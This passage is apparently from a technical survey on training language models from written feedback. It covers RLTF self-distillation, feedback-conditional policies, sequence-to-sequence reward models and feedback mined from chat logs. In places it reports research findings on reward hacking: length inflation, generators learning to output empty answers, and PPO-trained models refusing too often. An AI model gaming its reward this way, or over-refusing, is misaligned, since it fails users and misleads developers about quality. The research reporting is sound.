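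The second cost is the conversion. RM-NLHF calls GPT-5 mini for each critique that it compares with a human one. Training runs for 1,200 steps, with 256 pairs per step and eight critiques per pair, and 22% of the pairs have human critiques, so it makes up to about 540,000 calls. If each call used 1,000 tokens, the total would be about $1,100 at GPT-5 mini's listed price of $2 per million tokens, or about $8,100 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's price of $15 per million.

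These comparisons and the updates to MetaRM also slow training down. The table gives seconds per training step.

| Reward model | Verdicts only | RM-NLHF, comparing while the model writes | RM-NLHF, comparing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 156 | 196 | 289 |
| 32B | 655 | 766 | 874 |

With the faster arrangement, the increase in time is 26% for the 7B model and 17% for the 32B model. Over 1,200 steps on the researchers' 32 graphics processors, the extra time would total about 13 hours for the 7B model and 37 hours for the 32B.

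Both of these are incurred only once, but the computation for writing critiques at scoring time recurs whenever the reward model is used. Critic-RM has to write a critique, token by token, before every score, and its best result required 32 critiques per answer for a gain of half a point over using one. RM-NLHF can only compare two answers at a time, so it scored groups of answers for GRPO through a double-elimination tournament. With eight answers, this takes 14 or 15 matches. If each judgment were 500 tokens long, scoring the answers to a single prompt would require about 7,000 tokens.

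Finally, the converter makes mistakes. GPT-5 mini disagreed with the researchers on 14% of the 49 critiques. In the grid experiment, 29% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong even when volunteers had followed the instructions, although some of these errors may have been the volunteers' own. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 or a reasoning model cut the agent's errors by 23% and 30% respectively, so the converter caused a substantial share of them, and such errors should become less common as models improve. Converted labels can still be more accurate than those the agent derived from comparisons, which were wrong 36% of the time because the agent credited or blamed every square on which two attempts differed.

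### The case for fixed formats

Developers have good reasons to keep using labels and scores. Scoring takes little compute, and at small model sizes it is also more accurate. On the seven benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, Skywork-Reward, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 68.7%, more than five points above the 7B version of RM-NLHF. The two have different base models and training data, so the difference may not be due to the format. Among larger models, RM-NLHF with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of an ordinary reward model with 70 billion. But a reward model may score millions of answers during reinforcement learning, so a small, fast one can be the better choice even if it is slightly less accurate.

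Labels are also easy to combine. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Written feedback can't be combined by majority vote. One annotator may object to the budget, another to the missing owners and a third to the tone. Converting their feedback then requires deciding whether they disagree or noticed different things. RM-NLHF compares the model's critique with human feedback as if that feedback had one set of core points.

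Fixed formats are also easier to audit. In Ye's training data, annotators marked the chosen answer as only "slightly better" in 86.6% of pairs and "significantly better" in 0.8%, so a developer can see from a simple count that most of these preferences are weak. To learn the same from written comments, someone has to read them or trust a language model to do so. Checking whether a conversion was faithful takes even more work, because an auditor has to compare each label with the comment it came from. This is possible only if the developer has kept the comments.

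## Experiments that train on written feedback without converting it

A generator can read a comment and act on it, so a developer could skip the conversion and train on the comment itself. But comments are usually unavailable after training, when a person wants a good answer on the first try, so the generator has to learn to answer well without them.

### Learning from an answer written after feedback

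Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, call this setting reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). A generator attempts a problem, a critic comments on the attempt, and the generator tries again after reading the problem, its first attempt and the critique. Each attempt also gets a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the main test, the generator has one attempt and no critique.

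The generator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The critic had to give concrete hints in under 200 words and say whether the generator's attempt was correct. The generator had to write its second attempt as a fresh solution that did not mention the critique, so that the same text could also serve as a first attempt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO can reward both the generator's first attempt and its second attempt, made after a critique, but this may teach the generator only to use critiques. The researchers saw this on Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. After two-attempt GRPO, the generator solved 63.6% of puzzles with a critique but only 35.2% on the first attempt.

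Their first method, self-distillation, makes the generator more likely to write the second attempt when it sees only the problem. Training weights each second attempt by

A = R(second attempt) − average R(first attempts),

where R is the reward. If two of eight first attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct second attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.

GRPO normally subtracts the average of the second attempts instead. That fails when critiques work well, because a group in which all eight second attempts are correct gives no training signal. If each attempt had a 95% chance of success, this would happen in about two thirds of groups. Subtracting the first attempts' average avoids the problem until the first attempts are all correct too.

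Self-distillation also uses a somewhat biased update. The generator writes its second attempts after reading a critique, so an unbiased update would multiply each attempt's weight by the attempt's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the average logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities was 142, a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Such extreme ratios would make training unstable, so the researchers leave the correction out.

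### Learning to predict the critique

The other method, feedback modeling, trains the generator to write the critic's comment. It adds the loss

−ln π(critique | problem, first attempt)

to ordinary two-attempt training, multiplied by 0.2. The same network therefore practices solving and judging.

The table shows results for first attempts without a critique. DAPO and DeepMath are the sets of math problems used for training. The last two rows are writing tests scored by language models from 1 to 10.

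| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
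| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The largest gains came on puzzles, where the same program generated the training and test problems. On MATH500, the two methods beat two-attempt GRPO by 2.0 to 5.8 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the gain from 5.8% to 8.8% is less than one extra problem.

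Training on both attempts with rewards alone can sometimes improve the first attempt a great deal, contrary to Song and colleagues' general conclusion. In Binary Matrix, where the task is to find each cell's distance to the nearest zero, two-attempt GRPO reached 95.0%. In Shortest Path, the generator has to find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues observed that one-attempt GRPO got stuck on answering "infeasible" to everything. Two-attempt GRPO scored almost the same, 38.4%, so it may have got stuck in the same way.

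Feedback modeling also gives evidence on whether learning to judge improves generation. Two-attempt GRPO uses the same critic and number of attempts as feedback modeling, so the two differ mainly in whether the generator practices predicting critiques. Adding this practice raised accuracy by 52.8 points on Knights and Knaves and by 4.4 or 5.8 points on MATH500. This agrees with the self-verification experiment, in which Qwen models trained only to judge solved more problems, and extends the finding to another model family. Unlike the Qwen models, however, this generator also learned from critiques written by a much stronger model.

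The researchers also had the trained generator critique and revise its own answers for up to five rounds on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Feedback modeling made these revisions more useful than reinforcement learning on the critiques alone did, but the improvement leveled off after a few rounds.

### What critiques add to rewards

To test whether the content of the critiques matters, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The generator still had two attempts and the same rewards, so the explanations must have contributed something. The researchers published these results only as plots and did not run the same test with feedback modeling. That test would show whether learning to predict a bare verdict helps as much as learning to explain it.

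They also give a mathematical argument for why critiques help. Training can change a network's weights in many directions. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer with a reward of zero doesn't change the weights, so all the information comes from successes. If a fraction ε of attempts succeed, the signal-to-noise ratio in any one direction is at most √ε, and the generator needs on the order of 1/ε attempts for a reliable estimate of which way to change its weights. With one success in a thousand attempts, the ratio is at most about 0.03.

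Even a very large number of attempts may not be enough, because successful answers can all resemble one another and so change the weights mostly in the same few directions. Critiques are available for failed attempts too, and critiques of different mistakes can change the weights in different directions.

The researchers calculate how far training on critiques alone would move the weights in the directions that rewards neglect. After T steps, the expected squared distance is

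ρ²λ² × (T × V + T² × M²),

where ρ is the step size and λ is the weight of the critique loss. V measures how much the pushes from individual critiques vary within the neglected directions, and M is the size of their average push there. If V and M are above zero, training makes progress in directions where rewards give almost no signal.

This calculation relies on strong simplifications. It treats all attempts as coming from the untrained generator, although a real generator's attempts change as it learns. It also evaluates every push at the starting weights and reduces critiques to a fixed set of types. Most importantly, the researchers assume that V and M are positive, which nearly assumes the conclusion.

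The weights can also move without the model improving, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove any gain in reward. Even critiques made of random words could push the weights in varied directions, so V could be positive for them too. The theory explains how critiques could supply a missing signal, but the evidence that this signal is useful comes from the experiments.

### How much of the gain may be distillation

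The critic has about 29 times as many parameters as the generator, so the training may simply be distilling the larger model into the smaller one. In a published Shortest Path example, the critique lists every cell on the correct route. In a math example, the generator adds two numbers incorrectly and the critique gives the correct sum. If the generator copies such an answer into its second attempt and then learns to write it as a first attempt, it is learning from the critic's solution. Feedback modeling is even more directly distillation, because the generator learns to reproduce the critic's own words.

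Not every critique gives away the answer. The one in the Knights and Knaves example explains that the reasoning is circular and suggests testing assumptions for contradictions. Still, the critiques were informative enough to raise the generator's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3% on the second attempt, before any training.

Two useful controls would be training the generator directly on the critic's solutions and using a critic no stronger than the generator. Without these, the experiments show that text from a strong model can improve a weaker one, but not how much of the improvement depends on the text being feedback.

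The feedback was also simulated, by a critic instructed to be specific and helpful. A person may write "this is confusing" or object to something that was correct. Song and colleagues expect that real comments would need filtering.

Both methods also use a numerical reward. Self-distillation uses it to weight the second attempts, and feedback modeling adds its loss to ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore compare reward alone with reward plus text, and cannot show that text could replace the reward. Self-distillation could count as a conversion, since it turns the critique into a refinement, as imitation learning from language feedback does. The researchers also tested a version closer to that older method. It imitated only correct second attempts and did worse than the weighted version.

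### Other work on self-distillation

In self-distillation more generally, one network acts as both teacher and student. The teacher reads extra text, and the student, which doesn't see that text, learns to answer as the teacher does. Researchers had already used this to train a model to follow specific instructions without having them in its prompt.

According to Song and colleagues, the teacher in three related papers from January 2026, by Hübotter and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Shenfeld and colleagues, sees a successful solution rather than a comment on the student's attempt. Hübotter and colleagues also use text feedback from running code, such as error messages. This feedback does not come from a larger language model, which removes one source of distillation, but it is only available for tasks that a program can run. It is often also available when the model is in use, so there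 is less need to train the model to do without it.

### Asking for an answer that would get good feedback

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, leave the reward out of the training objective. They collect answers and a comment on each one, then train a generator to write the answer given the prompt and the comment. After training, the generator receives a prompt and a favorable comment, such as "Accurate and clear", and writes an answer that would fit the comment. They call this generator a feedback-conditional policy (FCP).

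If training succeeds completely, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x, given a comment c, is

π(y|x, c) = π_ref(y|x) × p(c|x, y) / p(c|x),

where π_ref is the original generator, p(c|x, y) is the probability that the answer would receive the comment, and p(c|x) is the comment's average probability over all the generator's answers.

Suppose the original generator writes a meeting summary with the wrong budget decision 60% of the time and one with the right decision 40% of the time. Readers call the wrong summary "accurate and clear" in 10% of cases and the right one in 50%. Multiplying each summary's probability by its rate of this comment gives 0.06 and 0.20, so a generator conditioned on receiving the comment writes the right summary about 77% of the time.

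Dividing both sides by π_ref(y|x) and taking logarithms gives an implicit reward, as in DPO, equal to ln p(c|x, y) minus a term that does not depend on the answer. An FCP could therefore in principle also serve as a reward model, giving an answer a different score for each comment a reader might make. Luo and colleagues test it only as a generator. Its scores might be as sensitive to wording as those of other implicit reward models.

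Training on comments also lets the generator learn from mixed feedback. One answer might be "correct but hard to follow" and another "clear but wrong". A generator that learns from both comments may be able to write an answer that is correct and clear, even if the training data contains few such answers.

### Comments compared with scores

Luo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 7B and used GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, to comment on its answers. The generator first trained on a fixed set of answers and comments. In a second stage, called bootstrapping, it wrote new answers while conditioned on favorable comments, received new comments on those answers, and trained on both.

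The comparison methods were GRPO, with numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model only on correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Math | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
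| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP with bootstrapping | 38.7% | 47.8% |

This is one of the closest available tests of how much is lost when a comment is converted into a rating. GPT-5-nano wrote the comment and the score in the same response, so both came from the same reading of the answer. The comments gained only 0.3 points over the best score-based method in each column, which could easily be chance. A score may lose little on these tasks because the most important fact about an answer is whether it is correct. The difference could be larger for essays or advice, which the researchers did not test.

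GRPO may not be the strongest baseline for this comparison, because it used GPT-5-nano's scores even for math, where a program could have checked the final answers. FCP matched GRPO only with some tuning. Its math accuracy rose from 35.3% with one training update per round of new answers to 38.7% with larger rounds and four updates per round.

FCP also relies more on labels and scores than the paper's title suggests. For the first stage, the researchers kept only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, and picked one of each to receive comments. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments were favorable enough to condition on later. Neither the labels nor the scores enter the training loss, but a developer with only written comments would need another way to make these choices.

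The generator learned to produce answers that matched the comments it was given. On MATH500, its accuracy after the first stage was 68.5% when conditioned on a fully positive comment and 17.1% when conditioned on a fully negative one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under the positive comment. Training on poor answers therefore need not make the good ones worse, as long as the comments let the generator distinguish the two.

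Conditioning on comments can also destabilize bootstrapping. Some favorable comments praised answers for being concise, so the generator wrote shorter ones. These received more such praise, and further training shortened the answers again. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

Luo and colleagues also compared comments in the style of a professional reviewer with vaguer ones in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic". With the default settings, the model scored 35.3% on math after training on reviewer-style comments and 32.8% after training on user-style comments, compared with 27.0% for the untrained model. This suggests that imprecise comments can still be useful. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comments, and it may have judged more consistently than real users would.

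Another baseline, critique fine-tuning, trained the model only to write GPT-5-nano's comments on the answers. Its math accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Feedback modeling in RLTF also trains a model to write critiques, but it improved problem solving. One likely reason is that RLTF kept rewarding the generator for solving problems while it learned to predict critiques. RLTF's critiques were also more detailed, and Luo and colleagues note that critique fine-tuning can work well with detailed critiques. Practice at judging can apparently make a model worse at generating if it consists only of imitating short, general comments.

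### A reward model that rewrites the answer

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also describes its method as learning from language feedback, but the method uses no written comments. It trains a reward model on ordinary preference pairs to output text instead of a score. The model learns to write the chosen answer when given the rejected one, and to repeat the chosen answer unchanged when given that.

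PPO cannot use this text directly, so the method turns it back into numbers, one for each token of the generator's answer. A token gets +1 if it matches the reward model's version and no earlier token has differed. After the first difference, the reward model predicts each next token from the answer so far. A token that differs from the prediction gets −1 and one that matches gets 0.

Suppose the generator writes "The team approved the budget" and the reward model's version is "The team deferred the budget". Counting each word as a token, "The" and "team" each get +1, and "approved" gets −1, which marks where the error is. If the reward model then predicts "the" and "budget", both get 0.

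The experiments tested the method on two summarization tasks and on safety dialogues, with Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B as generators. On average, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to those from PPO with an ordinary reward model 76.9% of the time. The answers also showed fewer signs of reward hacking. On dialogue summaries, ordinary PPO raised Gemma 2B's average answer length from 147 to 162, while the new method kept it at 149.

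On safety dialogues, ordinary PPO made the generators refuse too often. It lowered the 2B generator's helpfulness score, assigned by a separate model, from −3.45 to −9.57, while training with the new rewards lowered it only to −4.14. GPT-4 also judged the new method's answers safer.

Zhou and colleagues also tried summing the token rewards into one number per answer, which discards the location of the errors. This still beat ordinary PPO in about 74% of comparisons on average, so most of the advantage here seems to come from training the reward model to write rather than from locating errors. Location mattered more for helpfulness in the safety dialogues, where the 2B model's score fell to −9.16 with summed rewards.

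This approach has a weakness similar to that of implicit reward models. The reward model compares the generator's words with its own, so it may penalize a good answer that is worded differently. The negative rewards also encouraged empty answers, which contain no mistakes. When the researchers removed the positive rewards, the 7B generator learned to write nothing 86% of the time.

### When comments make learning faster

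The experiments do not show how much faster a learner could improve with comments than with scores. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies this question mathematically. In the paper's setting, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a comment, but never sees the reward. The learner considers many hypotheses about the task, each of which specifies the reward for every action, and rules out those that conflict with the comments.

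They measure the difficulty of a task by its transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, before each action, two hypotheses still fit all the earlier comments but predict clearly different rewards for that action. The dimension is small if comments settle the rewards quickly.

Suppose a learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps and S possible choices for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. Ignoring constant factors, the table shows how the dimension grows for four kinds of feedback and gives approximate values for L = 5 and S = 10.

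| Feedback | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

With only a verdict on the whole solution, the learner may have to try nearly every combination. If the feedback names the first wrong step, the learner can work out one step at a time, with at most about ten tries per step. A developer who reduces "the third step is wrong" to "incorrect" may therefore be discarding an exponential advantage. Converting the comment into step labels would keep the error's location and most of this advantage, so the result is a stronger argument against coarse formats than against conversion itself.

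The example describes a learner with no idea which steps are likely. A language model usually has a good idea, so the practical difference should be much smaller. The example's theory is also about a learner that interprets comments as it goes, without changing its weights, so the theory does not predict how well training on comments will work.

Comments do not always help. If they are random text with no connection to the reward, the dimension is infinite and no method can learn from them. If a comment reveals only the reward, the learner gains nothing over seeing the reward directly. Xu and colleagues prove that learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards, provided that the learner can tell whether a hypothesis fits a comment and that the comments, on average, fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. A reader who consistently praises the wrong thing would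 violate the second condition.

Their algorithm, HELiX, is guaranteed to have a total shortfall from the best possible reward that grows, over T attempts, at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of this dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per attempt therefore approaches zero. At the slowest rate this bound allows, a hundred times as many attempts would reduce the average by about two thirds. The researchers also report that HELiX did better than standard prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper.

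A misread comment can make a learner discard the right hypothesis. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses this with TRACE, a method that tests each interpretation of a comment before relying on it. On a recommendation task, one version of TRACE found a successful answer within 20 tries in 73% of cases, compared with 42% for the best prompting method tested. When the researchers corrupted the interpretations, TRACE was more robust than a method that accepted them directly, provided it could still reliably detect the false ones.

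## Feedback extracted from real conversations

In the experiments so far, researchers asked annotators, volunteers or language models for comments. Chatbot users also react to answers unprompted, for instance by writing "that's wrong" and repeating the question. Chat logs contain a great many such messages, but users write them to get a better answer rather than to produce training data, so a model first has to identify which messages are feedback.

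### Finding feedback in chat logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback users give in conversation into five categories. They started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models, and removed those that were offensive or not in English. They found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, 101 pieces in total.

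| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error and nothing more | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

To find feedback automatically, the researchers gave these definitions to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, along with each conversation. The model quoted any feedback it found and named the category, and a script discarded quotations that did not appear in a user's message. On the hand-labeled conversations, the model returned 134 pieces of feedback. Of these, 58 (43%) were correct, which was a little over half of the real cases. The model put only 38 of those 58 in the right category, but it never mistook praise for a complaint.

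Many of the extractor's errors were debatable. One user asked a model how it worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?" The extractor labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new request. Two people labeling the same conversations also sometimes disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

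Run on the whole collection, the extractor returned 173,859 pieces of feedback. If 43% of them are correct, about 75,000 are real.

A later attempt with a different model did not solve the problem. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label every message after the first in 108 conversations. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. By the researchers' counts, about 83% of the messages contained feedback, so flagging messages at random should have been more precise. Either the detector was very poor or the published figures measure different things.

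### How often users explain themselves

Annotators explain their choices because the task requires it, so laboratory studies cannot show how often people would explain themselves unprompted. In the LMSYS sample, only 18 of the 101 pieces of feedback pointed out an error and gave information about how to fix it. Users most often reacted by rephrasing their request, so a reader has to infer the complaint from the difference between the two versions.

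In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were first requests, 40% were new requests, 27% were retries with feedback, 5% were retries without feedback, and 1% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback. This may mean that people explain more as a conversation goes wrong, or only that people who got a good answer have already left.

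These shares depend heavily on how feedback is distinguished from new requests. By Jin's figures, about 45% of messages after the first are praise or another attempt at the same request. Liu and colleagues hand-labeled 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and found feedback in 165 of the 179 messages after the first, or 92%.

Neither collection shows what users thought when they gave no feedback. About two thirds of the LMSYS conversations ended after one answer, and those users may have been satisfied or may have given up. The extractor found feedback in about 12% of the million conversations, and nearly all of it was negative. Even if the extractor made no mistakes, the share of dissatisfied users could be anywhere from about one in ten to more than three quarters.

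### One message with three meanings

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the budget meeting, gets one of 120 words and replies "no, shorter". The reply could mean at least three things.

| What the user means | Type of message | What the training data should record |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for 50 words" | Error | Shorter is better for anyone who sets this limit |
| "That one is fine for the files, but now I need one to text to Priya" | New request | Nothing against the first answer |
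| "I like short answers" | Personal taste | Shorter is better for this user |

The extractor's instructions give "No. I wanted you to..." as an example of a correction, so the extractor would probably label all three as corrections. The shorter summary would then be the chosen response in all three refinement pairs.

In the first case the pair is sound, because the request includes the word limit and a reward model can learn to check it. In the second, the pair penalizes an answer the user was happy with. In the third, it teaches the reward model to apply one person's taste to everyone.

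Users disagree about how long answers should be. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 36% preferred concise answers, 50% preferred expansive ones and 14% had no clear preference. If each user with a preference contributed one pair of answers that differed only in length, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn to give the longer answer a 58% chance of being preferred. A generator trained on that model's scores would then write longer answers for everyone, including users who prefer concise ones.

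One remedy is to remove feedback that reflects personal taste. In a follow-up study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% of the feedback met this test. A human reviewer judged 86% of a sample of these verdicts correct.

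Jin and colleagues instead keep feedback that reflects a user's taste and record whose taste it is. They use a language model to summarize each user's past conversations in a "persona", which they add to the prompt during DPO training. The model being trained can then learn from the preference pair that short answers are better for this kind of user. Neither remedy helps if nothing in the conversation or the user's history shows what the user meant by "no, shorter".

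### Judging an answer by the reaction it would get

When users say nothing, a language model can predict what they might have said. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) turn this prediction into a reward and call the method Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR).

The researchers wrote ten positive and ten negative reactions for each of three qualities: whether the answer showed understanding, was engaging and followed instructions. "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" are two of them. A language model reads a prompt and an answer and calculates how probable each reaction would be as the user's next message. The score for each quality is

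average ln p(positive reaction | prompt, answer) − average ln p(negative reaction | prompt, answer),

and the reward is the average of the three scores.

For example, suppose that after an accurate meeting summary, the log-probability of "That makes perfect sense!" is −12 and that of "That makes no sense!" is −17. The score is the difference, 5. If the log-probabilities after an inaccurate summary are −14 and −15, the score is 1. The model gives the positive reaction a higher probability in both cases, but by a smaller margin after the inaccurate summary.

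To make preference pairs, a generator writes several answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest reward becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one, unless their rewards are tied. The generator then trains on these pairs with DPO.

The judge is an ordinary generator that predicts what a person would write. It has no linear head and was not trained on preference labels for this purpose. Despite the method's name, the scores reflect the model's predictions of how users would react and use no real user's follow-up.

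The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of answer pairs and average correlation with ratings on four other sets.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, probability of the answer itself | 56.3% | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 8B, FLR | 66.4% | 0.433 |
| Llama 3 8B, FLR after training on written feedback | 71.0% | 0.577 |
| Qwen2 7B, probability of the answer itself | 56.7% | 0.107 |
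| Qwen2 7B, FLR | 63.6% | 0.320 |
| Qwen2 7B, FLR after training on written feedback | 70.0% | 0.575 |
| ArmoRM, trained on about a million preference pairs | 76.3% | 0.496 |

ArmoRM's accuracy leaves out one test set that it had trained on. On the other seven, the best version of FLR averages 72.2%.

The same Llama network was ten points better at judging answers when it predicted the user's reaction than when it used the probability it assigned to each answer as the score. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' results.

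For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers took evaluators' comments from UltraFeedback and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them in the first person, as a user might. They then reversed the chat roles so that the model learned to write the comments as the user. (The paper gives the number of comments as 100,000 in one place and about 10,000 in another.) None of the comments were used as labels, yet accuracy rose by 4.6 points for Llama and 6.4 for Qwen. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, however, Llama's accuracy fell from 63.2% to 55.9%, while Qwen's rose from 55.3% to 69.3%.

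FLR also helped train generators. Pairs scored by the original Llama model raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.7% to 33.2%, and pairs scored by the fine-tuned version raised it to 34.2%. With ArmoRM as the judge, on a different set of prompts, the win rate reached 41.4%.

### Whether users' comments improve a generator

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 8,448 examples of positive feedback from the LMSYS chats. A human annotator preferred the new model's answers to the original's 77% of the time. But the original had only been pretrained, so almost any chat data would have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the new model beat the original 78% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on random chats beat it 75% of the time. With two reward models as judges, the gap between the two fine-tuned models was 6 and 4 points. Training on complaints as negative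 examples as well added another 1 to 4 points.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the first answer and the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each kind of answer. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

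| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it follow explicit instructions less closely. This could happen with a complaint like "No, shorter", because the training example pairs the original request with a short answer, but nothing in the request explains why the answer should be short.

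Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison using preference pairs of rewritten and original answers. In a test that simulates how WildChat users would rate answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.5% before training, 46.3% after training on answers rewritten from scratch, and 52.0% after training on answers rewritten with the user's feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, the two trained versions scored 34.7% and 35.2% respectively, so the feedback helped mainly with the kind of users who had given it.

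The researchers used reward models to discard poor pairs. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The paper describes Meta's research on public ChatGPT conversations, not how the company trains its products on its own users' chats.

### Whether a judge can recognize the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that user feedback looks unhelpful partly because automatic judges miss the improvements it produces. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

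They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions, without seeing the feedback, in cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint. It preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time when Gemini had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen had. The remaining cases included ties as well as wrong choices.

These results for real conversations are unreliable, because a language model decided whether each complaint was resolved, and its agreement with a human annotator was low (kappa 0.24). In a more reliable controlled test, the researchers planted errors in good answers, which made success easier to check, and the kappa rose to 0.81. The judge still preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time for Gemini's revisions, compared with 81% for Qwen's. Filters like Jin's, which discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, may therefore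 remove real corrections.

The planted errors also make it possible to measure directly what is lost when a comment is reduced to a bare label. The table shows how often each model fixed the error.

| Feedback given to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

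For both models, being told only that the answer was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of the full comment. A language model wrote the comments, and the test covers revising an answer, not training on the result.

### Training on the next message directly

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the extraction and the preference pairs. Their method is a form of self-distillation. The model calculates the probability of each token in an answer twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. The token's advantage is

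ln( π(token | conversation, next message) / π(token | conversation) ).

If "approved" has a probability of 0.6 before the model reads "the budget was deferred" and 0.1 afterwards, its advantage is about −1.8, and training makes the word less likely. The training signal therefore falls on the word that the comment corrects. In the researchers' examples, an unrelated next message, such as a multiplication problem, left the advantages close to zero, so the method didn't need an extractor to decide whether the message was feedback.

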